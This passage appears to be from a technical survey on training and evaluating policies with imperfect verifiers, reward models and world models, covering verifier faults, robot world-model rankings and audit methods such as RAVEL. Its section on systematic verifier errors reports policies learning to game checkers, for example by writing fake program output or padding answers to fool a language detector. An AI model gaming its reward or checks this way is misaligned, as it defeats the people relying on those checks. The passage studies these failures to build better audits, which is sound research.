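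Suppose a policy writes two answers equally often. One proxy gives the better answer 0.51 and the worse one 0.49, while another gives them 0.90 and 0.10. Both proxies use the full range from 0 to 1 on other answers, which this policy almost never writes. They rank the two common answers correctly, but their reward variances are 0.0001 and 0.16. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. With everything else equal, this minimum is about 12 times as long for the first proxy. Low variance makes the gradient small and, as they prove, keeps it from growing quickly.

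They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate proxy can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. This is possible because pairwise accuracy counts all pairs equally, even those that hardly matter for reaching the best output. For example, a proxy that gives the best of ten outputs the highest reward but ranks the other nine in reverse order gets only 9 of 45 pairs right.

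The same proxy can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. For instance, it may give clearly different scores to a weak model's good and bad answers but nearly equal scores to everything a stronger model writes. A general ranking of reward models therefore cannot show which one suits a particular starting policy.

The theorem covers updates without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. That division enlarges small differences, along with any noise in them, but it cannot create a difference between equal scores, such as those from Arunkumar and colleagues' outcome-only verifier. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions held in experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters. In some of these, training on a proxy with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

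### Which measures predicted the result of training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes a harm-aware version of ranking accuracy that ignores errors that are unlikely to do harm according to its theory. It counts a case as correct if every rejected output scores below either the preferred output or the policy's average proxy score for that prompt. Suppose the preferred output scores 0.3 and the rejected one 0.4. If the policy's average is 0.5, training discourages both outputs, and the case counts as correct. If the average is 0.35, training encourages the rejected output, and the case counts as an error. A weighted version gives more weight to outputs that the policy is likely to produce.

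The experimenters trained four language models, each with 13 reward models, and used another reward model as the reference. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did and led to a better choice of reward model, but the correlations with improvement stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so small differences between the measures could easily be due to chance. Weighting by probability did not consistently help.

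Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared a wider range of measures with the results of full training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, covers 12 metrics in 12 domains. It contains 16,038 human choices between answers from 20 language models, and 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts for which a program can check correctness. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. They then collected 12,190 votes on the trained models through Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from anonymous models.

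Pairwise accuracy on the human choices predicted the votes best. The benchmark's correlation with the votes was 0.77, and the correlation for accuracy was 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. Accuracy on the checkable answers predicted the votes less well, partly because people do not always prefer the correct answer. One reward model with 20 billion parameters was more accurate on these answers than its seven-billion-parameter version (0.63 against 0.60), but people liked the policy it trained less (an Arena score of 1173 against 1204). The untrained model scored 1178.

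Spearman's and Kendall's correlations had almost no predictive value in this study. However, Frick and colleagues calculated them from rankings of the 20 language models, after combining each model's results over many answers. Rank correlation may still be useful for comparing individual candidates in an audit.

The training method also limits what we can conclude from the study. Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a reward model chooses a better and a worse answer for each prompt and the policy learns from these fixed pairs. The reward model never scores new outputs during training, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit the reward model's faults. The study included only nine reward models, so the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.77 is wide, roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The true correlation is probably lower than 0.77, because this was the best result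 from many metrics.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), another benchmark for reward models, includes a test with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that does score new outputs during training. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained similarly good policies. The paper reports the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which may hide damage that appeared later in training.

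These results support using agreement to exclude bad proxies and then choosing among the rest on other grounds, such as cost. After their training runs, Plesner and colleagues tried a rule that picks the cheapest verifier that agrees with a frontier model on at least 80% of criteria, or the cheapest of all if none does. Policies trained with the verifiers it picked scored on average 2.7 points below the best available choice, and grading cost 99.7% less than with the frontier models. On the full set of medical questions, however, the rule lost 6.2 points and captured less than half of the possible improvement. Always choosing Gemma 4 26B lost only 1.0 point on average, but Plesner and colleagues knew the training results when they picked it.

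### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

Studies of imperfect verifiers seem to contradict one another largely because they examine different kinds of error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) studies mostly random errors in training Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. In the main test, the trainer reversed every test result for a whole group of programs with probability p, so passes became failures and vice versa. With p up to 20%, the average reward on other problems stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached without noise. It was about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower from 40%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate loss at that rate.

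Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If a fraction p of groups is reversed, the average advantages are (1 − 2p) times their correct values, so at p = 0.2 the policy still gets 60% of the usual push in the right direction. Errors that affect individual programs are worse because they change the comparison within a group. At a 10% error rate, the best reward was 0.864 with individual programs reversed and 0.891 with whole groups reversed, although the 0.864 comes from only two runs.

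Some models tolerate random errors much less well than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% after training without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors, which depend on what the policy writes. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with an exact checker, and built specific faults into the verifier. They call the result a delay if the true reward rises late but reaches about its usual level, a plateau if it stops rising too early, and a collapse if it falls.

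| Fault in the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects all answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers that are close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy was 85.6% with a sound verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault. With "Certainly", the model began its answer with the word and still worked through the sum. Learning stopped once nearly every answer contained the word, because nearly all of them then got the same reward. With "python", the model wrote what looked like program code and made up its output, so training reinforced a method that gave wrong answers.

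Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the outputs that contain a trigger. If four of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A trigger that appears in one correct and two wrong answers has a conditional advantage of (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33. In their experiments with many three-token triggers, common triggers tended to cause collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually faded. Rare triggers with a positive one could still spread, because training also encouraged the correct answers that contained them.

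A verifier with a lower error rate did not always do less harm to training. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the right number with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but gave worse results, probably because it taught the model to guess consistently too high or too low. Two models also learned the arithmetic from a verifier that rejected all English answers, even though its initial error rate was close to 100%. One first learned to answer in Chinese, and the other first learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

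Rejecting correct answers does more harm when the policy has no way to avoid it. A policy can switch to another format or language, but it cannot make a checker accept a correct answer that differs from a wrong answer key. If the checker rejects every correct answer to a problem, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that problem. *TinyV*, a study of false rejections in mathematics, concludes that they severely impair training. Citing that study, Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and that repairing such errors raised the trained model's average score from 51.82 to 54.46.

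*Rate or Fate?* (2026) makes a comparison that those experiments do not, between false rejections and an equal amount of false acceptance. It covers random errors in training a three-billion-parameter model to write programs. With random errors, the strength of the learning signal is roughly proportional to J, which is one minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. Gupta and Joshi report that, with J at 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% without errors. The difference between the two kinds of error is small, so what the policy can do about an error seems to matter more than its direction.

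Random errors are relatively mild because no behaviour reliably triggers them. The "python" fault rewarded the same behaviour every time, so training could reinforce that behaviour. But persistent errors are not always harmful. Zhang's leaky tests had only a small effect.

A developer can look for dangerous triggers before training, but a small audit gives little information about each one. Egashira and colleagues estimated trigger frequencies and conditional advantages from 10,240 answers by the untrained model, using an exact and practically free checker. In a random audit of 50 answers, a behaviour that occurs in 5% of answers would appear only two or three times, too few to tell whether its conditional advantage is positive or negative.

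## World models that misjudge values but rank policies correctly

An error that is the same for every candidate does not affect a comparison between them, whether the candidates are single answers or whole policies. So a world model can be badly wrong about how often each policy succeeds and still identify the best one. This works only if its errors are similar for all the policies, and the evidence for that is mixed.

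### Scoring a policy inside a world model

To score a robot policy, a developer lets it act inside the world model, starting from a picture of the scene and an instruction. A judge, usually a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), then decides from the generated video whether the robot completed the task. The share of successes over many runs is the policy's estimated success rate.

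In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this closed-loop evaluation because the policy responds to what the model has generated. They note that many world models predict well from real footage but get much worse in a closed loop, where each prediction builds on earlier ones.

In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) ran an early test on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with the conventional simulator as the reference. They scored the OpenVLA policy on four groups of tasks, then added random noise to its actions and scored it again on all the tasks together.

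| Policy and tasks | Success rate in the simulator | Success rate in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, "Spatial" tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, "Object" tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, "Goal" tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, "Long" tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

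The world model underestimated the original policy and overestimated the noisy versions, probably because it tends to predict false successes when actions differ from those in its training data. Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that it still ranked the results correctly within each part of the table. But the first four rows rank tasks, not policies, and the world model's results for the two lower noise levels are too close to tell apart.

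Comparing the two parts of the table gives a less favourable result. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the original policy succeeds 67% of the time in the simulator and 42% in the world model. The version with the least noise succeeds 9% of the time in the simulator and 50% in the world model. The two world-model scores are close enough that their order could be due to chance, but they don't reflect the difference of nearly 60 points in the simulator.

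*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the published version of this work, compares policies' success rates in the world model with those on real robots. It reports that the two are highly correlated and that the world model preserved the order of policies across versions, sizes and training checkpoints. The WorldGym project page shows runs of three policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran one part of the benchmark with three policies on 17 tasks, giving 51 policy-task combinations.

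A correlation over 51 such combinations is weaker evidence than it appears that a world model ranks policies correctly. A world model that captured only which tasks are hard would get a positive correlation even if it could not tell the three policies apart. Three policies also have only six possible orders, so a random guess is right one time in six.

### How good the reported agreement is

Other studies use a few more policies. *WorldEval* (2025) reports a strong correlation with real experiments and names four of the policies it tested. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real robot trials, based on eight policies and 4,188 generated runs. With eight policies, the usual 95% interval is about 0.94 to 1.00, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With five policies, a correlation of 0.60 would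 have an interval from about −0.60 to 0.97, and with three the standard formula gives no interval. Generating more runs would not narrow these intervals, because the uncertainty comes from the number of policies.

The Pearson correlation also depends on which policies are compared. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) points out that when policies perform about equally well, small differences in the real results can change the correlation drastically. It proposes the mean maximum rank violation instead. For each policy, this metric takes the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these values over the policies. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore raises this metric only slightly.

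*PrimeSim* (2026) shows that a world model's estimates can correlate strongly with true success rates and still fail to identify the best policy. It compares two world models on eight policies with success rates from 29.3% to 85.0% in the LIBERO simulator. Its own model ordered all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. The comparison model had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the three best policies. It predicted 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7% for policies with true rates of 79.0%, 82.0% and 85.0%, so it ranked the best policy last of the three. The first two errors were similar, at 12.0 and 12.7 points, which kept those policies in the right order, but the third was 18.3 points. Among these three policies, the mean maximum rank violation is 0.05, or five percentage points.

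On real robots, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, tested eight checkpoints of one policy family on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged the generated videos. The predicted success rates were too low but ranked the checkpoints well. When the team changed the scenes, for example by adding unfamiliar objects for the robot to pick up, all the policies did badly, which made them harder to rank.

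Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results in *WorldFailBench*. They tested seven world models with five policies on 20 simulated two-armed tasks. They calculated the correlation between true and predicted success rates separately for each task and averaged over tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not raise the correlation. The averages ranged from −0.307 to 0.597. Repeating the runs in the simulator itself gave 0.942, so random variation does not explain the low figures.

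The world models also misjudged how the policies failed. For the best of them, the correlation was 0.597 for success rates but only 0.052 for the stage of the task at which each policy failed. In one example, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. A developer who relied on these predictions would greatly overestimate the policy's robustness.

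The differences between studies partly reflect the world models. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that one of the seven, Ctrl-World, often generated false events when the robot touched an object, which made runs hard to score. In *GigaWorld-1*'s experiments, following the robot's actions accurately over a long run mattered more for evaluating policies than realistic images did. The policies also matter. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that a model tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. Agreement measured on one set of policies may therefore not hold for another.

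### Why shared errors cancel

Ariq and Ahmad derive an exact expression for the error in a comparison between two policies. Let J(π) be the true expected return of policy π, with discount factor γ, and let Ĵ(π) be its return in the world model. For two policies π and μ, rearranging the terms gives

[J(π) − J(μ)] − [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(μ)] = [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] − [J(μ) − Ĵ(μ)]

The left side is the error in the comparison, and the right side is the difference between the model's errors on the two policies. If the model underestimates both policies' values by the same amount, the comparison is exactly right.

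The next step is to find where each policy's error comes from. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so the true values V and the model's values V̂ satisfy

V = r + γPV and V̂ = r̂ + γP̂V̂

Here r is the expected reward for the policy's next action, PV is the expected value of the next state, and the hats mark the world model's versions. Subtracting the second equation from the first, then adding and subtracting γPV̂, gives

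V − V̂ = b + γP(V − V̂), where b = r − r̂ + γ(P − P̂)V̂

The quantity b is the model's one-step error. It combines the error in the immediate reward with the error in the next state, which counts only if it changes the expected value. If the model predicts the wrong next state but assigns it the same value as the correct one, the mistake does not affect b.

The error V − V̂ also appears on the right, one step later. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives b + γPb + γ²P²b and so on, which is the discounted sum of the one-step errors the policy meets in the real environment. The discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

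J(π) − Ĵ(π) = E_π[b_π]/(1 − γ)

where E_π is the average over the states and actions that π encounters, with earlier ones counting more. These weights are the policy's *occupancy*. Subtracting the same expression for μ gives the pairwise identity:

[J(π) − J(μ)] − [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(μ)] = (E_π[b_π] − E_μ[b_μ])/(1 − γ)

Suppose a world model predicts a walking robot's movements correctly but underestimates its reward by 5 per step on rough ground and by 3 on smooth ground. Policy A spends half its discounted time on rough ground and policy B spends 40%, so their average one-step errors are 4.0 and 3.8. With γ = 0.9, these add up to total errors of 40 and 38. If the true returns are 100 and 90, the model's returns are 60 and 52. Both are far too low, but the model still ranks A above B, and its gap of 8 is close to the true gap of 10. A standard analysis that adds the two absolute errors would bound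 the error in this gap at 78, but the actual error is 2.

The identity also yields a bound that separates two reasons why errors may fail to cancel. Let c be a one-step error that the policies share, which may vary from state to state, and let ε_π and ε_μ be the most by which each policy's own one-step error can differ from c. Then

error in the comparison ≤ [ε_π + ε_μ + span(c) × TV]/(1 − γ)

The span is the difference between the largest and smallest values of c. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of one policy's occupancy that would have to move to match the other's. It is 0 if the two occupancies are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the example, both policies have exactly the shared error, so the first two terms are zero. The span is 5 − 3 = 2 and the distance is 0.1, so the bound is 2 × 0.1/0.1 = 2, which equals the actual error.

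If policy B avoids rough ground completely, its total error falls to 30 and its return in the model is 60, the same as A's, although A is actually better by 10. If A also spends all its time on rough ground, its error rises to 50 and its return in the model falls to 50, so it ranks below B. The world model is the same in both cases, but its ranking is wrong because the policies now spend their time in different places.

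The failure was more severe with the noisy versions of OpenVLA. The world model's score was 0.24 too low for the original policy and 0.41 too high for the least noisy version. Because these errors have opposite signs, the estimated difference between the two policies was off by 0.65.

Accurate values do not guarantee a correct ranking either. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a case in which a tiny error reverses the order of two actions. For example, if the actions succeed with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 but the model estimates 0.50 and 0.51, it ranks the worse action first. Choosing that action lowers the success rate by only one percentage point, whereas large errors that differ between policies can lead to a much worse choice.

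### RAVEL: using the model to order the audits

A developer cannot calculate this bound before deployment, because it depends on how the real environment behaves. Ariq and Ahmad therefore propose RAVEL (Relative Auditing of Value Errors in Learned models), a tournament that estimates the error in each comparison from a few real episodes.

The world model scores all the candidate policies, and RAVEL uses these scores to choose which comparisons to audit first. It audits a leading policy and a challenger by running both in the real environment from the same starting conditions. For each condition, it subtracts the model's predicted return from each policy's real return, then subtracts the challenger's result from the leader's. It adds the average of these differences to the model's predicted gap between the policies. If the model predicts a lead of 8 and the audits show that it underestimates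 this lead by 1.5 on average, the corrected gap is 9.5. This is a control variate with a coefficient of one.

RAVEL eliminates a policy only if the corrected gap is larger than its margin of error, never on a low world-model score alone. If the budget runs out while several policies remain, RAVEL can still return one of them, but it reports that the choice is unresolved. The real episodes must be held out from training. A developer can use the world model to draw up a shortlist, but any guarantee then covers only the policies on that list.

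The margin of error, or confidence radius, is

u = B√(2 ln(2K(K − 1)N/δ)/n)

where K is the number of candidates, N is the maximum number of audits per pair, n is the number done so far, and δ is the permitted probability that any interval is wrong. B is the largest possible error in a single audited comparison. With K = 8, N = 8, n = 8 and δ = 0.05, the fraction inside the logarithm is 2 × 8 × 7 × 8/0.05 = 17,920, and its logarithm is about 9.79. The radius is therefore B√(2 × 9.79/8), or about 1.56B.

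This is wider than the bound the developer had before any audits, since the model's gap is by definition within B of the true gap. Reducing the radius to B would take about 22 audits per pair, and reducing it to a tenth of B would take more than 3,000.

The formula protects against an error in any pair at any possible stopping point, so a developer can use earlier results to choose the next audit. This protection accounts for only part of the width, since the radius after eight audits would still be 0.96B for a single comparison fixed in advance. The radius is large mainly because the formula uses only the range of possible errors and allows for the worst case within it, even if the observed errors hardly vary.

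### What happened on two simulated tasks

Ariq and Ahmad tested these ideas on two simulated movement tasks, cheetah-run and walker-walk. For each task, they trained policies with three algorithms and three random seeds and kept five checkpoints from each run, giving 45 policies and 990 pairs. The world model was a group of five networks trained on 500,000 recorded steps. It predicted positions and velocities, which is much easier than generating video.

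The model ranked the policies well, even on walker-walk, where its predicted returns were substantially wrong. Kendall's tau was 0.962 on cheetah-run and 0.800 on walker-walk, so it misordered about 2% and 10% of the pairs of policies. On walker-walk, the highest return it predicted for any policy was 136.5, while the highest true return was 171.0.

Among checkpoints from the same run, errors cancelled much more on walker-walk than on cheetah-run. The error in a comparison was 0.106 times the sum of the two absolute errors on walker-walk and 0.674 times that sum on cheetah-run. Ariq and Ahmad had expected closely related policies to be the easiest to compare. This was true on walker-walk, where the model misordered 4.4% of pairs from the same run and 19.1% of pairs with different random seeds. On cheetah-run, however, errors cancelled least among checkpoints from the same run.

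The good rankings did not make the audits much more informative. Pairing two policies by running them from the same starting condition helps only if the model's errors on them rise and fall together from one condition to the next. The correlations between these errors were 0.007 and 0.090. If both errors vary equally, a correlation of 0.75 would halve the standard deviation of their difference, but one of 0.090 reduces it by less than 5%. In practice, pairing lowered the standard deviation by 2.5% on one task and raised it by 1.9% on the other.

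The model's errors on two policies can cancel on average without being correlated across starting positions. Suppose the model underestimates policy A by 46, 34, 44 and 36 from four starting positions and policy B by 36, 36, 40 and 40. The averages are 40 and 38, so the model's estimate of the average difference between the policies is off by only 2. But the correlation between the two sets of errors is zero, so knowing the error on A from one starting position does not help predict the error on B. Ariq and Ahmad suggest that the correlation is lost because two policies soon move differently even from the same starting position, and the model's errors then differ along their paths. On walker-walk, the correlation fell from 0.164 to 0.024 as the policies' occupancies grew further apart.

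RAVEL's intervals contained the true gap more than 99.7% of the time on both tasks, well above the intended level, but RAVEL could rarely use them to certify a decision. With eight audits, it could certify 13.2% of its decisions on cheetah-run and none on walker-walk. With two or four audits, it certified none on either task.

RAVEL can still pick a top candidate without certifying it. The table compares the normalised top-1 regret of its picks with that of successive halving, which uses only real episodes. Successive halving gives each candidate a few episodes, drops the worse half and repeats with the rest.

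| Real episodes | Cheetah-run, RAVEL | Cheetah-run, successive halving | Walker-walk, RAVEL | Walker-walk, successive halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model scores only) | 0.0004 | – | 0.0688 | – |
| 16 | 0.0031 | 0.0144 | 0.0322 | 0.0362 |
| 32 | 0.0031 | 0.0048 | 0.0189 | 0.0278 |
| 64 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 0.0183 | 0.0115 |

On walker-walk, RAVEL did better than successive halving with 16 or 32 real episodes, but worse with 64. On cheetah-run, the model's own ranking was already so good that 16 or 32 real episodes made RAVEL's choices worse, probably because they added more noise than information. Before the study, Ariq and Ahmad set a target for RAVEL to need half as many real episodes as successive halving. The ratios were 1.00 on cheetah-run, which means no saving, and 1.33 on walker-walk, so RAVEL missed the target on both.

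On walker-walk, the harder task, the regret from choosing by model score alone also rose from 0.047 with 8 candidates to 0.083 with 32, as expected from the optimizer's curse. On cheetah-run, it fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001 over the same increase.

This evidence comes from one preprint, which used two simulated tasks and no camera images or physical robots. The 200 pools of each size all came from the same 45 policies, so they are not independent tests. The results show that a world model can rank policies well without allowing an audit that needs few expensive evaluations, but they don't show how often this happens in robotics.

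### Optimising against the frozen model

Ranking existing policies is also easier than guiding the training of new ones. To test this, Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per task for 500 more steps inside the frozen world model. Average real return fell by 22.4 on cheetah-run and 28.5 on walker-walk, but average return in the model fell by only 4.6 and 17.5. One cheetah-run policy lost more than half its real return while its return in the model rose slightly.

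The model now made ranking errors in 30% of cases on cheetah-run and 20% on walker-walk. Two or four audits detected none of these errors. Eight audits detected two thirds of them on cheetah-run but none on walker-walk. With only ten policies per task, each percentage represents just a few cases.

The proxy score did not rise on average, so this was not typical reward hacking. Ariq and Ahmad describe it as a collapse that the model's scores largely failed to reflect. Because training failed to raise even the return it optimised, the result is a weak test of whether a policy can exploit the model. A more successful optimiser might find flaws that this one did not.

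A world model can therefore rank policies well without making audits cheaper, and neither property shows that it is safe to train against. Yu and colleagues similarly look for correct rankings and accurate values when a model is used to evaluate policies. When it is used to train them, they also want to know how easily a policy can exploit the model and how the model behaves in unfamiliar states.

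Recorded data may not be enough to answer those questions. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) studied a world model of a simulated lunar lander and tried to predict when planning with it would fail badly. They screened 108 summary measures that required no new interaction with the environment. None passed their statistical test, and the most promising one failed on new training runs.

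A more direct test is to train a policy inside the world model and then evaluate it outside. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with GRPO in *WorldArena 2.0*, using a conventional simulator for the final evaluation. They report that training in the learned models improved policies in the simulator, but large gaps remained when they transferred policies to physical robots.

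## Using audit results to correct rewards and world models

If an audit finds errors, the developer can reject the proxy, correct it, or keep it and veto the candidates it probably scores too high. The choice depends on the kind of error and on how many reference evaluations the developer can run.

| Response | When it fits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the proxy | Errors are common and follow no clear pattern | Enough reference evaluations to show that the proxy is poor |
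| Add a missing term | The proxy ignores something that a program can measure | A few clear examples of the fault |
| Refit the reward model | Errors depend on many features at once | Many candidates with reference scores |
| Veto suspect cases | The proxy is mostly useful, and a safe alternative exists for each case | Many pairs of proxy and reference scores |
| Retrain the world model | The predicted outcomes are wrong | Recorded executions, which need no scores |

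The simplest correction, subtracting the average error from every score, has no effect on GRPO training. A useful correction has to change the relative scores of candidates for the same prompt.

A missing term is the easiest fault to repair. For example, the sufficiency reward that Arunkumar and colleagues audited lacked a precision term, and a few padded explanations are enough to reveal the omission. Once added, the term applies to every output, including those outside the audit. Refitting a learned reward model is less predictable, because the model must learn which features matter from the audited cases alone.

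When a proxy combines a world model with a reward model, the developer also needs to know which one is causing errors. One test is to score the same candidates from predicted video and from recorded video. Kong and colleagues trained three reward models that differed only in their inputs, and used each to rank five short robot movements from the same starting position.

| Input to the reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best movement ranked first |
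|---|---|---|
| First image, instruction and actions | 55.9% | 30.0% |
| The same, plus predicted video | 57.8% | 33.1% |
| The same, plus recorded video | 64.3% | 50.5% |

Choosing at random would put the best movement first about 20% of the time. The predicted video added little, so a better world model could help considerably. But the reward model misordered more than a third of the pairs even with a recording of what happened, and no improvement to the world model would fix those errors.

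### Vetoing movements that the reward model overrates

Kong and colleagues trained a third model, which they call an auditor, to detect when the reward model's predictions were too high, and left the other two models unchanged. Their policies learn by imitating recorded movements, and they use the auditor to help choose which recordings to include.

Each movement has at most eight commands, sent at 20 per second, so it lasts no more than 0.4 seconds. Each starting position has an existing training example, and the policy supplies four alternatives, one from its most likely actions and three from random sampling. The world model generates a video of each movement, and the reward model predicts its utility on a scale from 0 to 1.

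The reference utility comes from executing the movement and multiplying Kong and colleagues' weighted sum by their safety factor, 0.35 + 0.65S, where S is the safety score. If S is below 0.34, the final utility is capped at 0.339. A movement with a safety score of 0.3 that is perfect in every other respect would get 0.545 from the multiplication, which the cap reduces to 0.339.

After training the reward model, Kong and colleagues froze it and ran it on separate data. They labelled a movement as overestimated if it met three conditions:

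- its predicted utility was at least 0.58;
- its executed utility was at most 0.42;
- the gap between the two was at least 0.20.

A movement with a prediction of 0.70 and a result of 0.40 meets all three conditions. If the result were 0.45, the movement would not meet all three, because the result would not be bad enough, even with an error of 0.25.

The auditor is a small network with about 25,000 parameters. It receives the reward model's predictions, measures of their uncertainty, and 20 simple facts about the generated video, such as its sharpness and how much it changes between frames. It learned to output a risk between 0 and 1 from labels obtained by executing movements, but it can judge a new movement without an execution.

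The acceptance rule considers only the movement with the highest predicted utility. This movement replaces the existing example if its predicted utility is more than 0.15 higher and its risk is at most 0.50. In one case, a robot arm had to push a block across a line. The existing example had a predicted utility of 0.62. The best alternative had 0.83, which was enough of an advantage, but its risk of 0.72 was too high, so the rule kept the existing example. Both movements got the block across the line, but the rejected one hit an obstacle.

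The next table shows the results as the parts of the rule are added one at a time. The middle columns cover 384 test positions, and the mean utility includes the positions that kept their existing example. The last column gives the success rate of policies trained on recordings that the same rules selected from 800 other positions.

| Rule | Replacements | Better than the existing example | Worse | Mean utility | Policy success |
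|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every existing example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4444 | 73.25% |
| Take the highest predicted utility | 310 | 91 | 219 | 0.4603 | 74.23% |
| Also require an advantage above 0.15 | 186 | 65 | 121 | 0.4587 | 74.78% |
| Also require a risk of at most 0.50 | 111 | 52 | 59 | 0.4602 | 76.25% |

Without a margin or an auditor, 219 of 310 replacements (71%) were worse than the examples they replaced. With both, 59 of 111 (53%) were worse. The auditor vetoed 75 of the 186 replacements that had passed the margin and was right about 62 of them.

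The mean utility hardly changed because the gains and losses from the 199 rejected replacements almost cancelled. The average gain per replacement was about 0.055 for the 111 accepted ones, compared with 0.020 for all 310. Both rules achieved only 37% of the gain possible from choosing the best movement at every position, which would have given a mean utility of 0.4871.

It is less clear why the policies improved by two percentage points when the mean utility of the selected movements did not improve. Perhaps bad examples hurt imitation more than good ones help it, or perhaps the utility formula leaves out something that matters for whole tasks. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

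The auditor also seems to detect bad replacements in general, not only overestimated ones. Only 23 of the 310 top-ranked alternatives met the definition of overestimation, so most of the 62 bad replacements it vetoed did not. When comparing an overestimated movement with one that was not, it assigned the higher risk to the overestimated one 77% of the time. It was equally good at identifying movements that were merely worse than the existing example.

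Part of the auditor's benefit came from accepting fewer replacements. In the training data, 348 alternatives passed the margin and the auditor accepted 230 of them. Kong and colleagues also trained policies on the 230 alternatives with the largest predicted advantage, a selection that needs no auditor, and those policies reached 75.55%. So about half of the improvement from 74.78% to 76.25% came from stricter selection, and the auditor itself added 0.70 points. The auditor's selection did better in all three training runs, but each method used the same selected movements every time, so the runs do not measure how much the result depends on that particular selection. The effect also varied by task. Compared with keeping every existing example, success rose from 43.0% to 48.7% on long tasks but fell by a point on one other group.

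Kong and colleagues applied the same auditor, with the same thresholds, to 300 movements by a physical robot arm. Among 60 selected movements, the number that completed the task without a collision or other fault rose from 35 to 42. However, the models scored recordings of the real movements rather than the world model's predictions, and the researchers did not train a policy on the results.

This is good evidence that a model can learn where a reward model's scores are too high, but the audit covered 32,000 simulated pairs. A physical robot working nonstop at the pace of the *RoboDojo* trials would need about 25 days to execute that many movements. The experiment also didn't use reinforcement learning. An overrated movement that the auditor misses adds one poor example to a fixed set of recordings, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy would get a high reward for it and produce more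 movements like it.

### Updating the world model during training

*Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) uses reinforcement learning and repeats the audit throughout the run. Its method, MERL, trains a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which is a policy that turns images and instructions into movements. MERL updates the world model and the reward model at every stage of training and uses their measured errors to limit how much the policy learns from imagined experience.

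Each stage begins with six new executions by the current policy. MERL uses them to train the world model to predict the next eight camera frames, and to train a small reward model, called the reward head, to estimate progress. The environment reports only whether an attempt succeeded, so MERL has to construct a target for each step:

q = z × γ^min(T − 1 − t, H − 1)

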